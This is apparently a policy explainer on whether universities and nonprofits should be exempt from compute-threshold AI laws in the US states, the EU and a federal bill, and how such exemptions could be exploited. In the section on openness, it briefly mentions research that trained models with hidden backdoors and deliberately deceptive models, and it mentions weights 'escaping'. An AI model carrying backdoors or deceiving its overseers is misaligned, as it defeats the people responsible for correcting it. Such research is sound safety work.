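# Should academic and nonprofit AI researchers be exempt from compute-threshold regulation?

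## What compute thresholds are and how the laws treat universities and nonprofits

A compute threshold is an amount of computation, set by law, above which the developer of an artificial intelligence (AI) model takes on legal duties. Since 2023, governments in the United States and the European Union have based most of their rules for the most advanced AI models on such thresholds. California's law is already in force. New York's and Illinois's take effect on January 1, 2027, and a bill in Congress would replace all three with a single federal law. The duties range from publishing a short description of a new model to paying for an outside audit every year.

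A compute threshold applies to the model, so on its face it treats companies, universities and charities alike. Some lawmakers have left it that way, and others have written exemptions. These can depend on who the developer is (an institutional exemption, for example for accredited universities) or on what the developer does (an activity exemption, for example for research whose sole purpose is scientific). New York's law combines the two, the EU's exempts an activity, and the other US laws, bills and orders have neither. Most of those others do limit their heavier duties to developers that also meet a size test, usually based on revenue or spending, and this test can matter more to a small nonprofit than any exemption.

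### Counting training compute

A model's training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations computers perform to train it, counted in floating-point operations (FLOPs). The figures are powers of ten, so 10^26 is a 1 followed by 26 zeros, or ten times 10^25.

The usual way to estimate the total is

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

where parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model and tokens are the words or pieces of words it processes in training. The 6 comes from the way a neural network learns. For each token the model first makes a prediction, which takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about twice as many, another four. A model with 10 billion parameters trained on 1 trillion tokens therefore needs 6 × 10^10 × 10^12, or 6 × 10^22 FLOP. It would take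 about 170 times as much to reach 10^25 and about 1,700 times as much to reach 10^26.

The estimate covers only the main training run. Developers then refine the model, often with reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers and learns from the scores they receive. California's law requires developers to also count the compute used for "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications" (*California Senate Bill 53*, 2025, in AGORA, an online archive of AI legislation). New York and Illinois use the same rule.

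That rule could alarm academic groups, many of which start from open weights, meaning a model's trained parameters, published for anyone to download, run and modify. If a company spent 10^26 FLOP on a model and a laboratory then adjusts it slightly, the total exceeds 10^26 FLOP. But California and New York seem to count only the laboratory's own compute, because they define a frontier developer as a person who "has used, or intends to use" that much computing power on the model. The EU is stricter. Under guidelines that the European Commission published in July 2025, someone who modifies a general-purpose model becomes responsible for it as a provider after spending more than about a third of the original training compute.

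### Why lawmakers use compute

Legislators are ultimately worried about what a model can do. The US state laws define catastrophic risk by outcomes such as expert-level help with a biological weapon or a cyberattack without human supervision. Nobody can test a model for those abilities before it exists, but developers have to know roughly how much compute they will use in order to book the machines.

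SB 53's criteria for revising its definitions reflect this reasoning. By January 1, 2027, and every year after that, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definitions. It has to consider how well people can tell before training whether the law will cover them, how complex that judgment is, and whether outsiders can verify it. Training compute meets all three criteria reasonably well, while a test of dangerous capabilities fails the first.

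The weakness of compute thresholds is that they measure how much computation went into training a model, not what the model can do. As training methods improve, the same ability takes less compute, so a fixed threshold catches fewer of the models that legislators had in mind. California's legislature acknowledged in its findings that models from smaller companies, or from behind the frontier, may one day pose significant catastrophic risk, and that the state may then need another law. Under the federal bill, a Commerce Department official could raise the thresholds by regulation, to avoid covering too many models, but could not lower them. The EU treats its threshold as a presumption that a developer can contest, and the Commission can also designate models that fall below it.

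Few developers currently exceed the US threshold. In *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*, the law firm Crowell & Moring counted a handful of models over 10^26 FLOP and cited projections of about 30 by 2027 and over 200 by 2030. Those projections are uncertain because developers seldom publish their training compute, so outsiders have to estimate it.

### The laws side by side

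President Biden's executive order of October 2023 introduced the 10^26 compute threshold repeated in later US texts. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. A later Trump administration order set up a voluntary regime for frontier models but specified no threshold, which Crowell & Moring note it left to the director of the National Security Agency. In California, academics argued both for and against SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed in September 2024. He signed the lighter SB 53 a year later.

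Governor Hochul signed New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act on December 19, 2025 and a rewritten, final version on March 27, 2026, according to Wiley Rein's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Governor Pritzker of Illinois signed SB 315 on July 6, 2026. It was the first state law to mandate independent safety audits of frontier models, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*.

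The federal bill is the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, which Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) dates to July 23, 2026. Its sponsors took it from a broader draft called the Great American AI Act, according to Baeza Garcia's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (2026). The bill is not yet law, and Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reported in mid-September that none of the AI bills to have left committee had reached the House floor.

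| Instrument and status | Compute threshold | Size test | Main duties | Academic and nonprofit developers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US executive order, October 2023 (revoked January 2025) | 10^26 FLOP; 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data | None | Report training activity, security measures and safety-test results to the federal government | No exemption; the duty to report on models fell on "companies" |
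| California SB 1047 (vetoed September 2024) | 10^26 FLOP; 3 × 10^25 for fine-tuning a covered model | Training cost above $100 million; fine-tuning cost above $10 million | Safety protocol, ability to shut the model down, yearly outside audit, no release at unreasonable risk | No exemption; "person" includes "any other nongovernmental organization" |
| California SB 53 (in force since January 2026) | 10^26 FLOP | Annual gross revenue above $500 million | All: transparency report, incident reports within 15 days, whistleblower protection. Large: published safety framework, risk summaries to the state | No exemption; the chapter does not define "person" |
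| New York RAISE Act (in force from January 1, 2027) | 10^26 FLOP | Annual gross revenue above $500 million | All: transparency report, incident reports within 72 hours. Large: safety framework, risk summaries, disclosure statement, fees | Exempts "accredited colleges and universities in New York state" to the extent that they are "engaging in academic research regarding artificial intelligence models"; also the Empire AI consortium. Nothing for other nonprofits |
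| Illinois SB 315 (in force from January 1, 2027; framework and audits from 2028) | 10^26 FLOP | Annual gross revenue above $500 million | All: transparency report, incident reports within 72 hours, whistleblower protection. Large: safety framework, yearly independent audit, fees | No exemption in the engrossed bill; "person" as in SB 1047 |
| EU AI Act (rules for general-purpose models in application since August 2025) | 10^25 FLOP, as a presumption | None | Evaluate the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, keep the model secure | Exempts models developed and put into service "for the sole purpose of scientific research and development" |
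| FRONTIER Act (House bill, July 2026) | 10^26 FLOP | Over 36 months. Large: revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI spending. Very large: above $5 billion and at least $10 billion | All: transparency report, incident reports within 72 hours, obedience to emergency orders. Large: safety framework, yearly audit, registration. Very large: assessment by a licensed outside body | No exemption in any of its nine sections; covers any "entity operating in interstate or foreign commerce" |

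The US laws and bills define a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. The EU uses the term "general-purpose model with systemic risk" (here, "systemic-risk model") for a model with the most advanced capabilities.

### What a small developer owes

A nonprofit that trains a frontier model but stays under the size test has few duties under the three state laws. Its transparency report need only list a website address, a way to contact the developer, the release date, the languages and types of output, the intended uses and any restrictions. A model card, the technical summary that many developers already publish, is enough if it contains these items. The nonprofit must also report critical safety incidents and must not make materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

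The report is due only when the developer deploys the model by making it available to a third party for use or modification. California and New York don't count sharing a model mainly to develop or evaluate it as deployment. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the engrossed text of SB 315, also excludes sharing a model mainly for "researching" it. This is the closest Illinois comes to a research exemption. It helps a laboratory that lends a frontier model to a few outside scientists, but not one that releases the weights to the public.

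In all three states, the attorney general's civil penalties apply only to large frontier developers. The maximum is $1 million per violation in California, and $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one in New York and Illinois. A small developer that skipped its transparency report would break the law without facing those fines, though in California its employees could still sue under the whistleblower rules. The federal bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), would penalize frontier developers of any size up to $1 million per violation of its transparency section, with each day counting separately. The Secretary of Commerce could also order a developer of any size to suspend work on a model that presented an imminent catastrophic risk.

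The size tests measure different things. The states count gross revenue from all sources, including affiliates' revenue, so a university would presumably have to include tuition and hospital income. The FRONTIER Act also requires heavy spending on AI, which few universities could match. SB 1047 would have counted neither revenue nor AI spending. According to AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), the bill's $100 million test priced the training run at average cloud rates, so a university with free time on a public supercomputer would have had to count that time as if it had paid for it. The FRONTIER Act counts only amounts "paid or incurred".

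### Whether a public university is a "person"

SB 1047, the RAISE Act and the engrossed SB 315 share a definition of "person" that lists individuals, companies, corporations, associations and "any other nongovernmental organization". The definition covers private universities and charities, but it is unclear whether it covers state universities. The word "other" implies that everything earlier in the list is also nongovernmental, which would exclude them. But many state universities are legally corporations, and corporations are on the list. New York's exemption also covers colleges and universities without separating public from private, which would be odd drafting if the act already excluded public ones. No court has ruled on the question because neither the New York nor the Illinois law is in force.

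SB 53 does not define "person" in its main chapter, so whether it covers the University of California depends on general rules about when a state statute binds public bodies. The 2023 executive order required "companies", which it did not define, to report on models, but it required "companies, individuals, or other organizations or entities" to report large computing clusters. The contrast suggests that the narrower word was deliberate, and that a university training a large model had a fair argument that it did not have to report. The FRONTIER Act uses "entity" without limiting it to nongovernmental bodies. However, the bill covers only models "made available or used in interstate or foreign commerce", so a university might argue that it does not apply to a model that never left the laboratory.

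### New York's exemption

Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) describes New York as explicitly exempting universities doing academic research, and California as having no broad exemption. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* describes the amended New York law in much the same way. Both summaries describe a broader exemption than the statute contains. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), which became the final RAISE Act, exempts accredited institutions "in New York state".

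The act has a wider geographic reach than its exemption. It applies to frontier models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part in ...". It would therefore cover a Massachusetts university whose frontier model New Yorkers could use, but the exemption, on its plain wording, would not. A Manhattan university with the same model would be exempt if the work was academic research. The legislature did not define academic research, and it is unclear whether the term covers running a public chatbot built on the model. A university that sold access to the model would have a much weaker claim, because the exemption applies only "to the extent" of the research.

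This clause does not exempt an independent nonprofit laboratory, even if its work is scholarly. The Empire AI consortium, a group of New York research institutions that share a state-backed computing center, has a broader exemption than universities because its exemption has no research condition.

### The EU's research exemption

The AI Act has no exemption specifically for universities. Article 2(6) exempts models developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, except for testing in real-world conditions. A company's research laboratory can also rely on both exemptions, and a university loses them once its model serves another purpose. Being public doesn't exempt a university, because the Act's definition of a provider expressly includes public authorities and other bodies.

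The difficult case is a university that trains a model for science and then posts the weights for anyone to use. Most of a provider's duties begin when it places a model on the market, which means first supplying it for distribution or use in the course of a commercial activity, whether paid or free. The Commission's July 2025 guidelines give download from a public repository as an example. Releasing the weights for free is therefore not enough to exempt the university, which would have to show that the release was not a commercial activity. Under the Commission's *Blue Guide* (2022), a general handbook on EU product rules, this is decided case by case, based on facts such as how regularly the supplier provides such products and what it intends, and a nonprofit can count as commercial. Recital 109 of the AI Act, which guides interpretation but is not binding, supports the university because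 it states that people who develop models for scientific research should not have to comply. These materials give a university a good argument that a single academic release is exempt, but they don't guarantee it.

The Act separately lets providers of open-source models skip some of the documentation that others must prepare, but not for systemic-risk models. A university that published the weights of a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP would have to rely on the research exemption or meet all the duties.

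### What federal preemption would do

The FRONTIER Act would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in third-party auditing, incident reporting and transparency about catastrophic risk. The sponsors' *Section-by-Section Summary*, from Rep. Trahan's office, lists SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as examples of the state laws the clause targets. If the clause worked as intended, New York's exemption for universities would have no effect, because the state could no longer enforce the duties it exempts them from. Any of those universities that trained a frontier model would come under the federal act, which has no similar exemption.

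## The case for an exemption

Universities and nonprofits publish their methods, train the scientists whom companies later hire, and check what companies claim about their own models. In *California AI bill SB-1047 sparks fierce debate* (Goldman, 2024), Yacine Jernite, a researcher at the open-source platform Hugging Face, said that models from public bodies, charities and coalitions of researchers play an "indispensable role in the scientific understanding and informed regulation of the technology". If regulation made these models rarer, both scientists and regulators would lose research they rely on.

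The second argument for an exemption is cost. Writing a safety protocol takes roughly as much work for a developer with no sales as for one with billions, and only the latter can recover the expense from customers. The version of SB 1047 that went before a California Assembly committee in June 2024, for example, required a written protocol with a yearly review, incident reports within 72 hours and, from 2028, a certificate from an accredited auditor. It also required a yearly certification under penalty of perjury, signed by the chief technology officer or "a more senior corporate officer". Few universities employ anyone whose job is to vouch for a research group's model in this way. William Wang, who holds a chair in AI at the University of California, Santa Barbara, told Governor Newsom that the bill would divert resources from core academic programs.

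Finally, critics say that researchers who are unsure whether a law covers them will drop projects before anyone enforces it.

These arguments were debated most fully in public in 2024, during the dispute over SB 1047. Most of the academics who objected wanted the whole bill defeated, often for reasons that had little to do with whether universities should get special treatment. One way to tell which objections support an exemption is to ask whether exempting universities would have solved the problem the critic described.

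### Fei-Fei Li's essay and the replies

The best-known academic critic was Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist who co-directs Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI. In *‘The Godmother of AI’ says California’s well-intended AI bill will harm*, Li (2024) warned that SB 1047 would be a "death knell" for academic AI.

One was the bill's shutdown requirement, which she called a "kill switch". She argued that programmers would hesitate to write code and collaborate if they feared that someone could delete the models they download and build on. The bill's text contradicted her on this point. Seven weeks earlier, *SB 1047* (2024), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's staff analysis for the June hearing, had set out amendments limiting the requirement to copies that the developer controls, so a developer could meet it by switching off its own hardware. The cognitive scientist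 Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University, made the same correction in an open letter to Li.

Li also objected that the bill would hold a model's original developer liable for other people's misuse, which no developer can fully predict. Marcus replied that the bill required only "reasonable safeguards" against a short list of critical harms, such as mass casualties and large cyberattacks. Senator Scott Wiener, the bill's author, said that the attorney general could sue only if a catastrophe occurred after a developer had skipped its safety evaluation or failed to reduce catastrophic risk. But according to the committee's summary, the bill also allowed court action over an imminent threat to public safety.

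Li had a better argument here than her critics allowed, and it appears in the committee's own analysis. Under the bill, the original developer stayed responsible for modified versions of its model until someone fine-tuned it with at least 3 × 10^25 FLOP. The committee compared that figure with what was known about GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model until shortly before. Leaked specifications suggested that OpenAI had trained it on 13 trillion tokens, while the company said that a model's behavior starts to change after fine-tuning on 50 to 100 examples, or roughly 200,000 tokens, about one 65-millionth of the original data. A developer would therefore have been responsible for an enormous range of changes made by strangers. The committee wrote of guaranteeing safety across that range, "It is not clear that this is possible." Its solution was to let a state agency revise the fine-tuning threshold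 from 2027.

This problem would have most affected companies deciding whether to publish their models' weights. Li's third reason was that computer science students learn by studying open-weight models, and she asked how universities could train students without access to "the proper models and data". But most of those models come from companies, so a university exemption would not have changed the companies' duties or their reasons for withholding weights.

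### Public and philanthropic developers

Jernite's objection supports an exemption, or at least different treatment. He agreed with the bill's aim of making developers more accountable. But he complained that its drafters had pictured large companies putting models into products, when a public body, a charity or a group of researchers pooling their resources might also train a covered model.

Supporters of the bill responded by pointing to its $100 million cost test. Marcus wrote that companies able to spend that much on a training run were "not exactly 'little-tech'". Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton, Stuart Russell and the Harvard legal scholar Lawrence Lessig made the same argument in their 2024 *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell*, which described such costs as out of reach for all but the largest startups.

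Li conceded that academic models fell below the threshold at the time, but wrote that academia would come under the bill if governments "were to rebalance investment in private and public sector AI", which she wanted them to do. The cost test would not have removed this concern, because it counted donated computing time, so a consortium could have passed $100 million without having money for lawyers or auditors. This case was hypothetical in 2024, and neither Li in her essay nor Jernite in Goldman's article asked for an exemption to cover it.

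The revenue tests in later state laws address much of this concern for small nonprofits, but perhaps not for large universities, whose tuition and hospital income may count as revenue. Under these laws, the cost argument is therefore strongest for large universities, which have more administrators than most charities but still earn little or nothing from their models.

The June version of SB 1047 treated universities as customers and advisers, but made no separate provision for them as developers. It required operators of large computing clusters to publish uniform prices, though it let them offer free or discounted access to academic institutions and for noncommercial research. It also reserved one seat for academia and another for the open-source community on the board that would oversee the new regulator.

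### How academics divided

In August 2024, faculty, postdocs and graduate students from seven University of California campuses signed a statement against SB 1047, along with postdocs and graduate students from Stanford and the University of Southern California. The California Chamber of Commerce, which was campaigning against the bill, published extracts (CalChamber 2024). It said the signers offered a "researcher-centric" view. They expected the bill to discourage open-source releases that research depends on, called AI risk forecasting unscientific, and thought the bill's "near-term carve outs for open-weight models" insufficient. The last objection is the closest any of them came to asking for an exemption, but a broader carve-out for open-weight models would have helped Meta as much as Berkeley.

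A petition for a veto, titled *Open Letter*, followed in September. The Berkeley professors Ion Stoica, Joseph Gonzalez and Matei Zaharia headed its list of 228 signatories, but only about 20 gave a university affiliation. Most of the rest were founders, executives, engineers and investors. Some worked in both academia and industry. Yann LeCun, for example, signed as a New York University professor while also serving as Meta's chief scientist. Surya Ganguli, an associate professor at Stanford, urged Newsom to "Regulate use cases" and not to make people afraid to release open-source models. He was arguing for a different kind of law, which would apply to a university's chatbot and a company's alike.

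Many researchers supported the bill, which had no exemption for academics or nonprofits. Bengio and colleagues called it "the bare minimum for effective regulation of this technology", and one of them, Lessig, had founded Creative Commons, which publishes the best-known licenses for sharing work freely. The Assembly committee's list of registered supporters in June included Chapman University and student groups at Harvard and MIT. It also included some of the nonprofits that an exemption would supposedly protect, such as the AI safety laboratories Redwood Research and FAR AI. The registered opponents were mostly trade associations and included no university.

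The committee also removed an exemption that let developers avoid most of the bill's duties by certifying that a model had no hazardous capabilities. According to the committee's analysis, the bill treated models above the compute threshold as inherently risky, so it made "little sense to fully exempt a subset" of them. The same reasoning would count against exempting a model because a university had trained it.

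### Whether uncertainty deters research

A chilling effect occurs when people give up lawful work for fear that a rule might apply to it. It is hard to believe that most academic laboratories are unsure whether a compute threshold covers them. A model with 10 billion parameters, for example, is so far below the US threshold that nobody training one could seriously think it was covered. Daniel Jeffries, who runs an AI startup, complained to Goldman that California's regulators "could move the threshold up or down". The committee's amendments would have let them change the compute figure from 2027, but not the $100 million cost test, which kept cheaper training runs outside the bill.

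A university planning a model near the threshold has more reason to be unsure. It might not know whether a state university counts as a "person", what New York means by academic research, or when the EU would treat a free release as commercial. A clear exemption would settle these questions, which is a legitimate reason to write one even if few institutions would use it.

The researchers who opposed SB 1047 were more worried about its effect on companies. Gonzalez wrote that the bill would kill open-source model development, which he called essential for AI research, "including work on AI safety". An Nvidia scientist who signed the same petition said that the open-source community relies on models that big organizations have already trained, and that the bill would make it too risky for those organizations to publish the weights. House Science Committee Democrats warned that developers would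 move to closed models. R Street's *Coalition letter on California bill SB 1047* added that losing open models could slow interpretability research, which studies what happens inside a model and usually requires access to its weights.

Exempting universities would not help, because the company would still have the same duties. An activity exemption could help if it also covered companies that share models with scientists. Illinois's clause on sharing models for research is a small step in that direction.

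There is little evidence that any of this would have happened. The evidence is mostly predictions, many of them written to persuade California's governor to veto SB 1047. But one signatory, Nous Research founder Jeffrey Quesnelle, wrote that his company had begun moving its offices out of California because of the bill. The move would not by itself have freed the company from the bill, though, because it applied to any developer doing business in the state, as Bengio and colleagues pointed out. Wiener told an interviewer that he had already amended the bill in response to open-source critics, according to TIME. Because the bill was vetoed, no one could observe how companies and laboratories would have behaved under it.

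### What remained after the veto

SB 53 is a poor test of those fears because it leaves out the provisions that caused them. It has no shutdown requirement and, according to Senator Scott Wiener's *WHAT THEY ARE SAYING*, creates no new liability for harms that AI systems cause. Li contributed to this change. After the veto, Newsom asked her to lead a working group with Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment and Jennifer Chayes of Berkeley. Wiener drew on the group's final report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), in writing SB 53, although the report endorsed no particular bill. Russell and Clark Barrett, co-director of the Stanford Center for AI Safety, supported the new law.

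California met the main academic objections by lightening the duties for every developer. New York exempted universities from the RAISE Act, but the AI Alliance, which IBM and Meta launched to promote open AI development, still ran an advertising campaign against the act in 2025. The alliance lists Cornell, a New York university that the exemption covers, among its founding members and collaborators. The campaign might mean that an exemption was not enough for universities that depend on companies' open models, or it might equally reflect the priorities of the companies in the alliance. Cornell's membership is no evidence that it approved the advertisements, so we can learn little from the campaign about what universities wanted.

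California may soon revisit the question, since Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on legislation in January. Recommendations that Newsom released in November 2026 would set baseline safety standards for all AI developers and require independent testing throughout training, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026). If legislators took "all" literally, the standards would cover academic laboratories far below today's thresholds. Unlike today's transparency reports, they would also apply before a model's release. An exemption would matter much more under such a law than it does under SB 53.

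### CalCompute

SB 1047 also proposed CalCompute, a public computing cluster that Wiener said would let startups, researchers and community groups take part in developing large-scale AI systems. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of the bill's sponsors, described the aim as "leveling the playing field for academics and startups". This addressed a complaint Li herself had made, that students and academic researchers had far less data and computing power than large technology companies, which put them at a severe disadvantage.

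SB 53 kept the plan, but that section of the law takes effect only once the legislature appropriates money for it. The statute, as reproduced by Counsel Stack, creates a 14-member consortium to design the cluster, with four seats for universities, other research institutions and national laboratories. The cluster should belong to the University of California if possible, and the state's Government Operations Agency must send the consortium's report to the legislature by January 1, 2027.

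The state has not funded CalCompute through its budget. StateScoop's *California researchers are mapping public AI resources to help communities keep pace* (2026) reported that the state left CalCompute out at the May 2026 budget review. The Legislative Analyst's Office's *Changes in University of California General Fund Spending* (2026) lists $152 million in one-time items for the university, including $5 million for stadium lighting at Berkeley, but none for CalCompute. An independent group that had been working with the agency then formed a consortium itself, with the agency's approval. The consortium includes researchers from seven California universities and New York's Empire AI, and still plans to report by January 1. *What Is CalCompute?*, by a coalition of University of California students, alumni and faculty, estimates that training a single leading model can cost $80–100 million.

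In a report of November 16, 2026, the Government Operations Agency recommended another source of funds, a surcharge on the fees that AI developers pay independent verification organizations to review models for safety risks. Newsom had signed a law in September to certify these organizations, according to the State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026). The agency wants CalCompute to give independent researchers enough computing power to test advanced models and look for security risks. Such testing takes far less compute than training a frontier model, so researchers could do it without coming near a threshold or needing an exemption.

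But if the state funded a cluster large enough for universities to train frontier models, public investment would carry academic developers over the threshold, as Li described. SB 53 has no exemption for them, so the state would be regulating universities for training models it had paid for.

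## The case against an exemption

A model's weights work the same way whoever trained them. If a model can give expert help with a biological weapon, the victims are no better off because a university built it. The Assembly committee that amended SB 1047 reasoned similarly. In *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Systems Not Covered by the AI Regulation*, Constantino and van der Linden (2025) made the same kind of argument about the EU AI Act's separate exemption for open-source systems. They asked what difference the license makes to someone the system has harmed, and called the distinction inconsistent.

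Academic groups also have a particular reason to publish weights, since this lets other scientists repeat and extend their work. Once people have downloaded the files, the university cannot recall them or make anyone install a corrected version. The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 required large developers to report the theft, escape or accidental release of a frontier model's weights within 72 hours, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie. A university that publishes its weights on purpose gives outsiders the same files they would get from a theft or accidental release.

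That version also required large developers to protect their models against theft, including by sophisticated attackers. An exempt university would have no such duty under the act, and campus networks have to admit students, visitors and outside collaborators, which makes model weights harder to guard. This is a reason to expect weaker security at universities, but not evidence that they protect weights less well than companies do. The concern also applies only when a university plans to keep the weights private, so opponents can't cite both theft and publication as dangers of the same model.

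The usual reply, made by several of SB 1047's critics, is that openness makes models safer because outsiders can find their faults. Scientists who can retrain a model can run tests that are impossible through a company's chatbot. Pistillo (2025), in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*, a memorandum from the safety organization Apollo Research, lists several such experiments, including one in which researchers trained models with hidden backdoors to see whether safety training would remove them. But someone who wants a model's help with a cyberattack can keep using the original copy after others fix its faults, so openness protects better against accidents than against misuse. Some of this research also needs only small models. One OpenAI study that Pistillo cites used an architecture similar to that of GPT-2, a 2019 model far below any compute threshold discussed here.

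Opponents also worry that companies could escape the law by reorganizing their projects to qualify for an exemption. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025) calls this kind of conduct "avoision", meaning that it defeats a law's purpose without breaking the law. Aalborg University's *The AI Act's Research Exemption* (2023) announced a seminar on a paper by Liane Colonna, a legal scholar at Stockholm University. According to the announcement, Colonna argued that a draft of the AI Act ignored how often public and private bodies now do research together. This would allow regulatory arbitrage, the use of gaps in a law to avoid its stricter rules. Whether such a scheme would succeed depends on how the legislature words the exemption.

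### A company that pays a university

Suppose that a company with no frontier model of its own signs a research agreement with a New York university. The company pays for the computing time, and the university trains a frontier model with more than 10^26 FLOP. If the project is academic research, the university has no obligations under the RAISE Act. The company then takes over the rights and sells access to the model, even though no one was required to have a safety framework for it during training.

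New York's legislature anticipated that a frontier model might be sold to a buyer that had trained nothing. The June 2025 version of its act defined a "large developer" as someone who had trained a frontier model and spent over $100 million on computing, so such a buyer would have escaped the act without a rule on transfers. According to Baker McKenzie, anyone who received full intellectual property rights in a frontier model, including the right to resell it, became its large developer if the seller kept none of those rights. The buyer then had to meet all the act's requirements from the transfer onward.

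The rule applied only to transfers of full rights, however, so it was easy to avoid. A university could keep a minor right, such as permission to resell the model to other colleges, and give the company an exclusive license for everything else. It could also publish the weights under a license that allowed commercial use. Competitors could then use the model too, but the company would still get a frontier model without a transfer of full rights.

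National Law Review's *New York's RAISE Act* (2026), a preview of the amended law, describes the condition differently. It says universities are exempt only if they do not later transfer intellectual property rights to commercial entities, so a university that sold those rights would lose its own exemption. Both accounts predate the March 2026 rewrite of the act, and neither settles whether the transfer rule survived. This matters because coverage under the final act depends on whose computing power went into the model. Without a transfer rule, a buyer could argue that it had used no computing power. A company that had paid for the machines would have a weaker argument, since a court might decide that it had used them through the university.

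The final act's other safeguard is the phrase "to the extent", which prevents a university from running an AI business under an exemption meant for its research. The phrase does less to stop a company from using the exemption by sponsoring research, because training a model may be real academic research even when a company pays for it.

The AI Act deals with the sale more directly. As Pistillo explains, its definition of a provider includes anyone who has a model developed and places it on the market under their own name. A company therefore couldn't avoid the rules by having a university do the training, but the rules would apply to the company only when it released the model. Providers of systemic-risk models are supposed to assess risks throughout development. An exempt university would have no duty to do this, so the company might avoid that early work. Bizzaro and Napolitano (2025) say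 in *Balancing Innovation and Regulation* that checking a model's compliance all the way back to its origin would be practically impossible.

### A nonprofit that controls a business

OpenAI's history shows that a developer's charitable status can reveal little about its business. OpenAI began as a nonprofit in 2015. In 2019, to raise money for computing and staff, it created a for-profit subsidiary that the nonprofit controlled. In October 2025 it turned the subsidiary into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public mission. The nonprofit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, kept control and about a quarter of the shares.

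If a law exempted every nonprofit developer, a charity with a commercial subsidiary could train models itself and license them to the subsidiary to sell. The charity would claim the exemption, and the subsidiary would argue that the law did not cover it because it had not trained the models.

No current law would allow this, because none exempts organizations just for being nonprofits. The state revenue tests also count affiliates' revenue, so the charity could not avoid the heavier duties by keeping the sales in another company. In the EU, a nonprofit has to show that its work is scientific, just as a company does. The OpenAI example is therefore a good argument against exempting all nonprofits, but it has little bearing on New York's clause.

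### A state-backed institute

A government could also fund an institute, give it an academic name and have it train models for the government's purposes. New York's exemption would not cover a foreign institute like this unless it were an accredited college or university in the state. But the state's legislature has already exempted one domestic state-backed group, Empire AI, without limiting what it can use its models for.

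The AI Act covers providers wherever they are based and includes public bodies, so the institute could not avoid it by calling itself academic. But the institute might not need the research exemption. The Act also excludes AI systems used exclusively for military, defense or national security purposes, regardless of what kind of organization uses them. Constantino and van der Linden report that the Dutch intelligence service already works with several Dutch universities on AI research. If a system built for national security later moves to civilian policing, the AI Act applies again, though they doubt anyone can guarantee compliance at that point. Removing the research exemption would not solve this problem.

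### A company that calls its internal work science

AI companies often use new models internally before selling them. Pistillo notes that OpenAI had GPT-4 available internally for six months before releasing it. A company that uses an unreleased model to write code and run experiments for its successor could tell a European regulator that the model is not on the market, and that the work is scientific research anyway.

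The AI Act partly supports the company's claim that the model is not on the market. Recital 97 excludes models used purely for internal processes that aren't essential to a product or service for others and don't affect people's rights. But the same recital treats a model as placed on the market once its provider builds it into an AI system and puts that system into service. Pistillo argues that a model must be part of a system to do AI research, because it needs tools, computing power and permission to use them. He adds that a provider can put a system into service for its own use. The Commission's guidelines also list use in internal processes as an example of placing a model on the market. Even so, Pistillo calls the Act's application to internal models an open question.

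The claim that the work is scientific research is weaker, because the EU AI Act requires science to be the "sole purpose" both of developing the model and of putting it into service. According to Meszaros, Huys and Ioannidis (2026), in *Challenges in applying the EU AI act research exemptions*, a model built for science and then used to treat patients is not exempt. A commercial diagnostic system that a university buys and uses only for research is not exempt either, because its developer had another purpose. They find it unclear whether the exemption covers a system that its developers began as a medical product but then used only for research.

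A company that uses a model to build its next product has a commercial purpose as well as any scientific one, so the word "sole" should exclude it. Recital 25 supports this reading because it treats product-oriented research separately and exempts it only until the resulting model or system goes into use. The Act doesn't define either kind of research, so Pistillo borrows a distinction from REACH, the EU's chemicals regulation. REACH defines scientific research as experiments under controlled conditions with less than one tonne of a substance a year. Product-oriented research includes scaling up production in a pilot plant.

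Pistillo takes two tests from this comparison, the scale of the work and its purpose. Training a deliberately flawed model to study deception would count as science, while making a company's chips run more efficiently would count as product development. But he acknowledges problems with both tests. The Large Hadron Collider is science on an enormous scale, and a model might discover a learning method that its developer later uses in commercial products. If exempt research has to stay at laboratory scale, a university that trained a model with more than 10^25 FLOP might fail the scale test even if it had no commercial plans.

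A company would prefer the comparison some scholars have made with the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, because its recitals interpret scientific research broadly, including technological development and privately funded work. The Commission has proposed adding a full definition to the GDPR itself, which will probably guide courts and future legislation, according to Wolters Kluwer's *Mission without definition no more?*. A broad definition would help a company argue that its work was scientific, but the company would still have to show that science was the only purpose.

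An exemption may be harder to enforce than to interpret. Constantino and van der Linden warn that an organization could use harmful AI internally "under the disguise of research", and ask how the people harmed would find out. California's SB 53 avoids some of this difficulty by requiring large frontier developers to assess and manage catastrophic risks from internal use of their models, whatever they call that use.

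### How the EU's wording affects researchers

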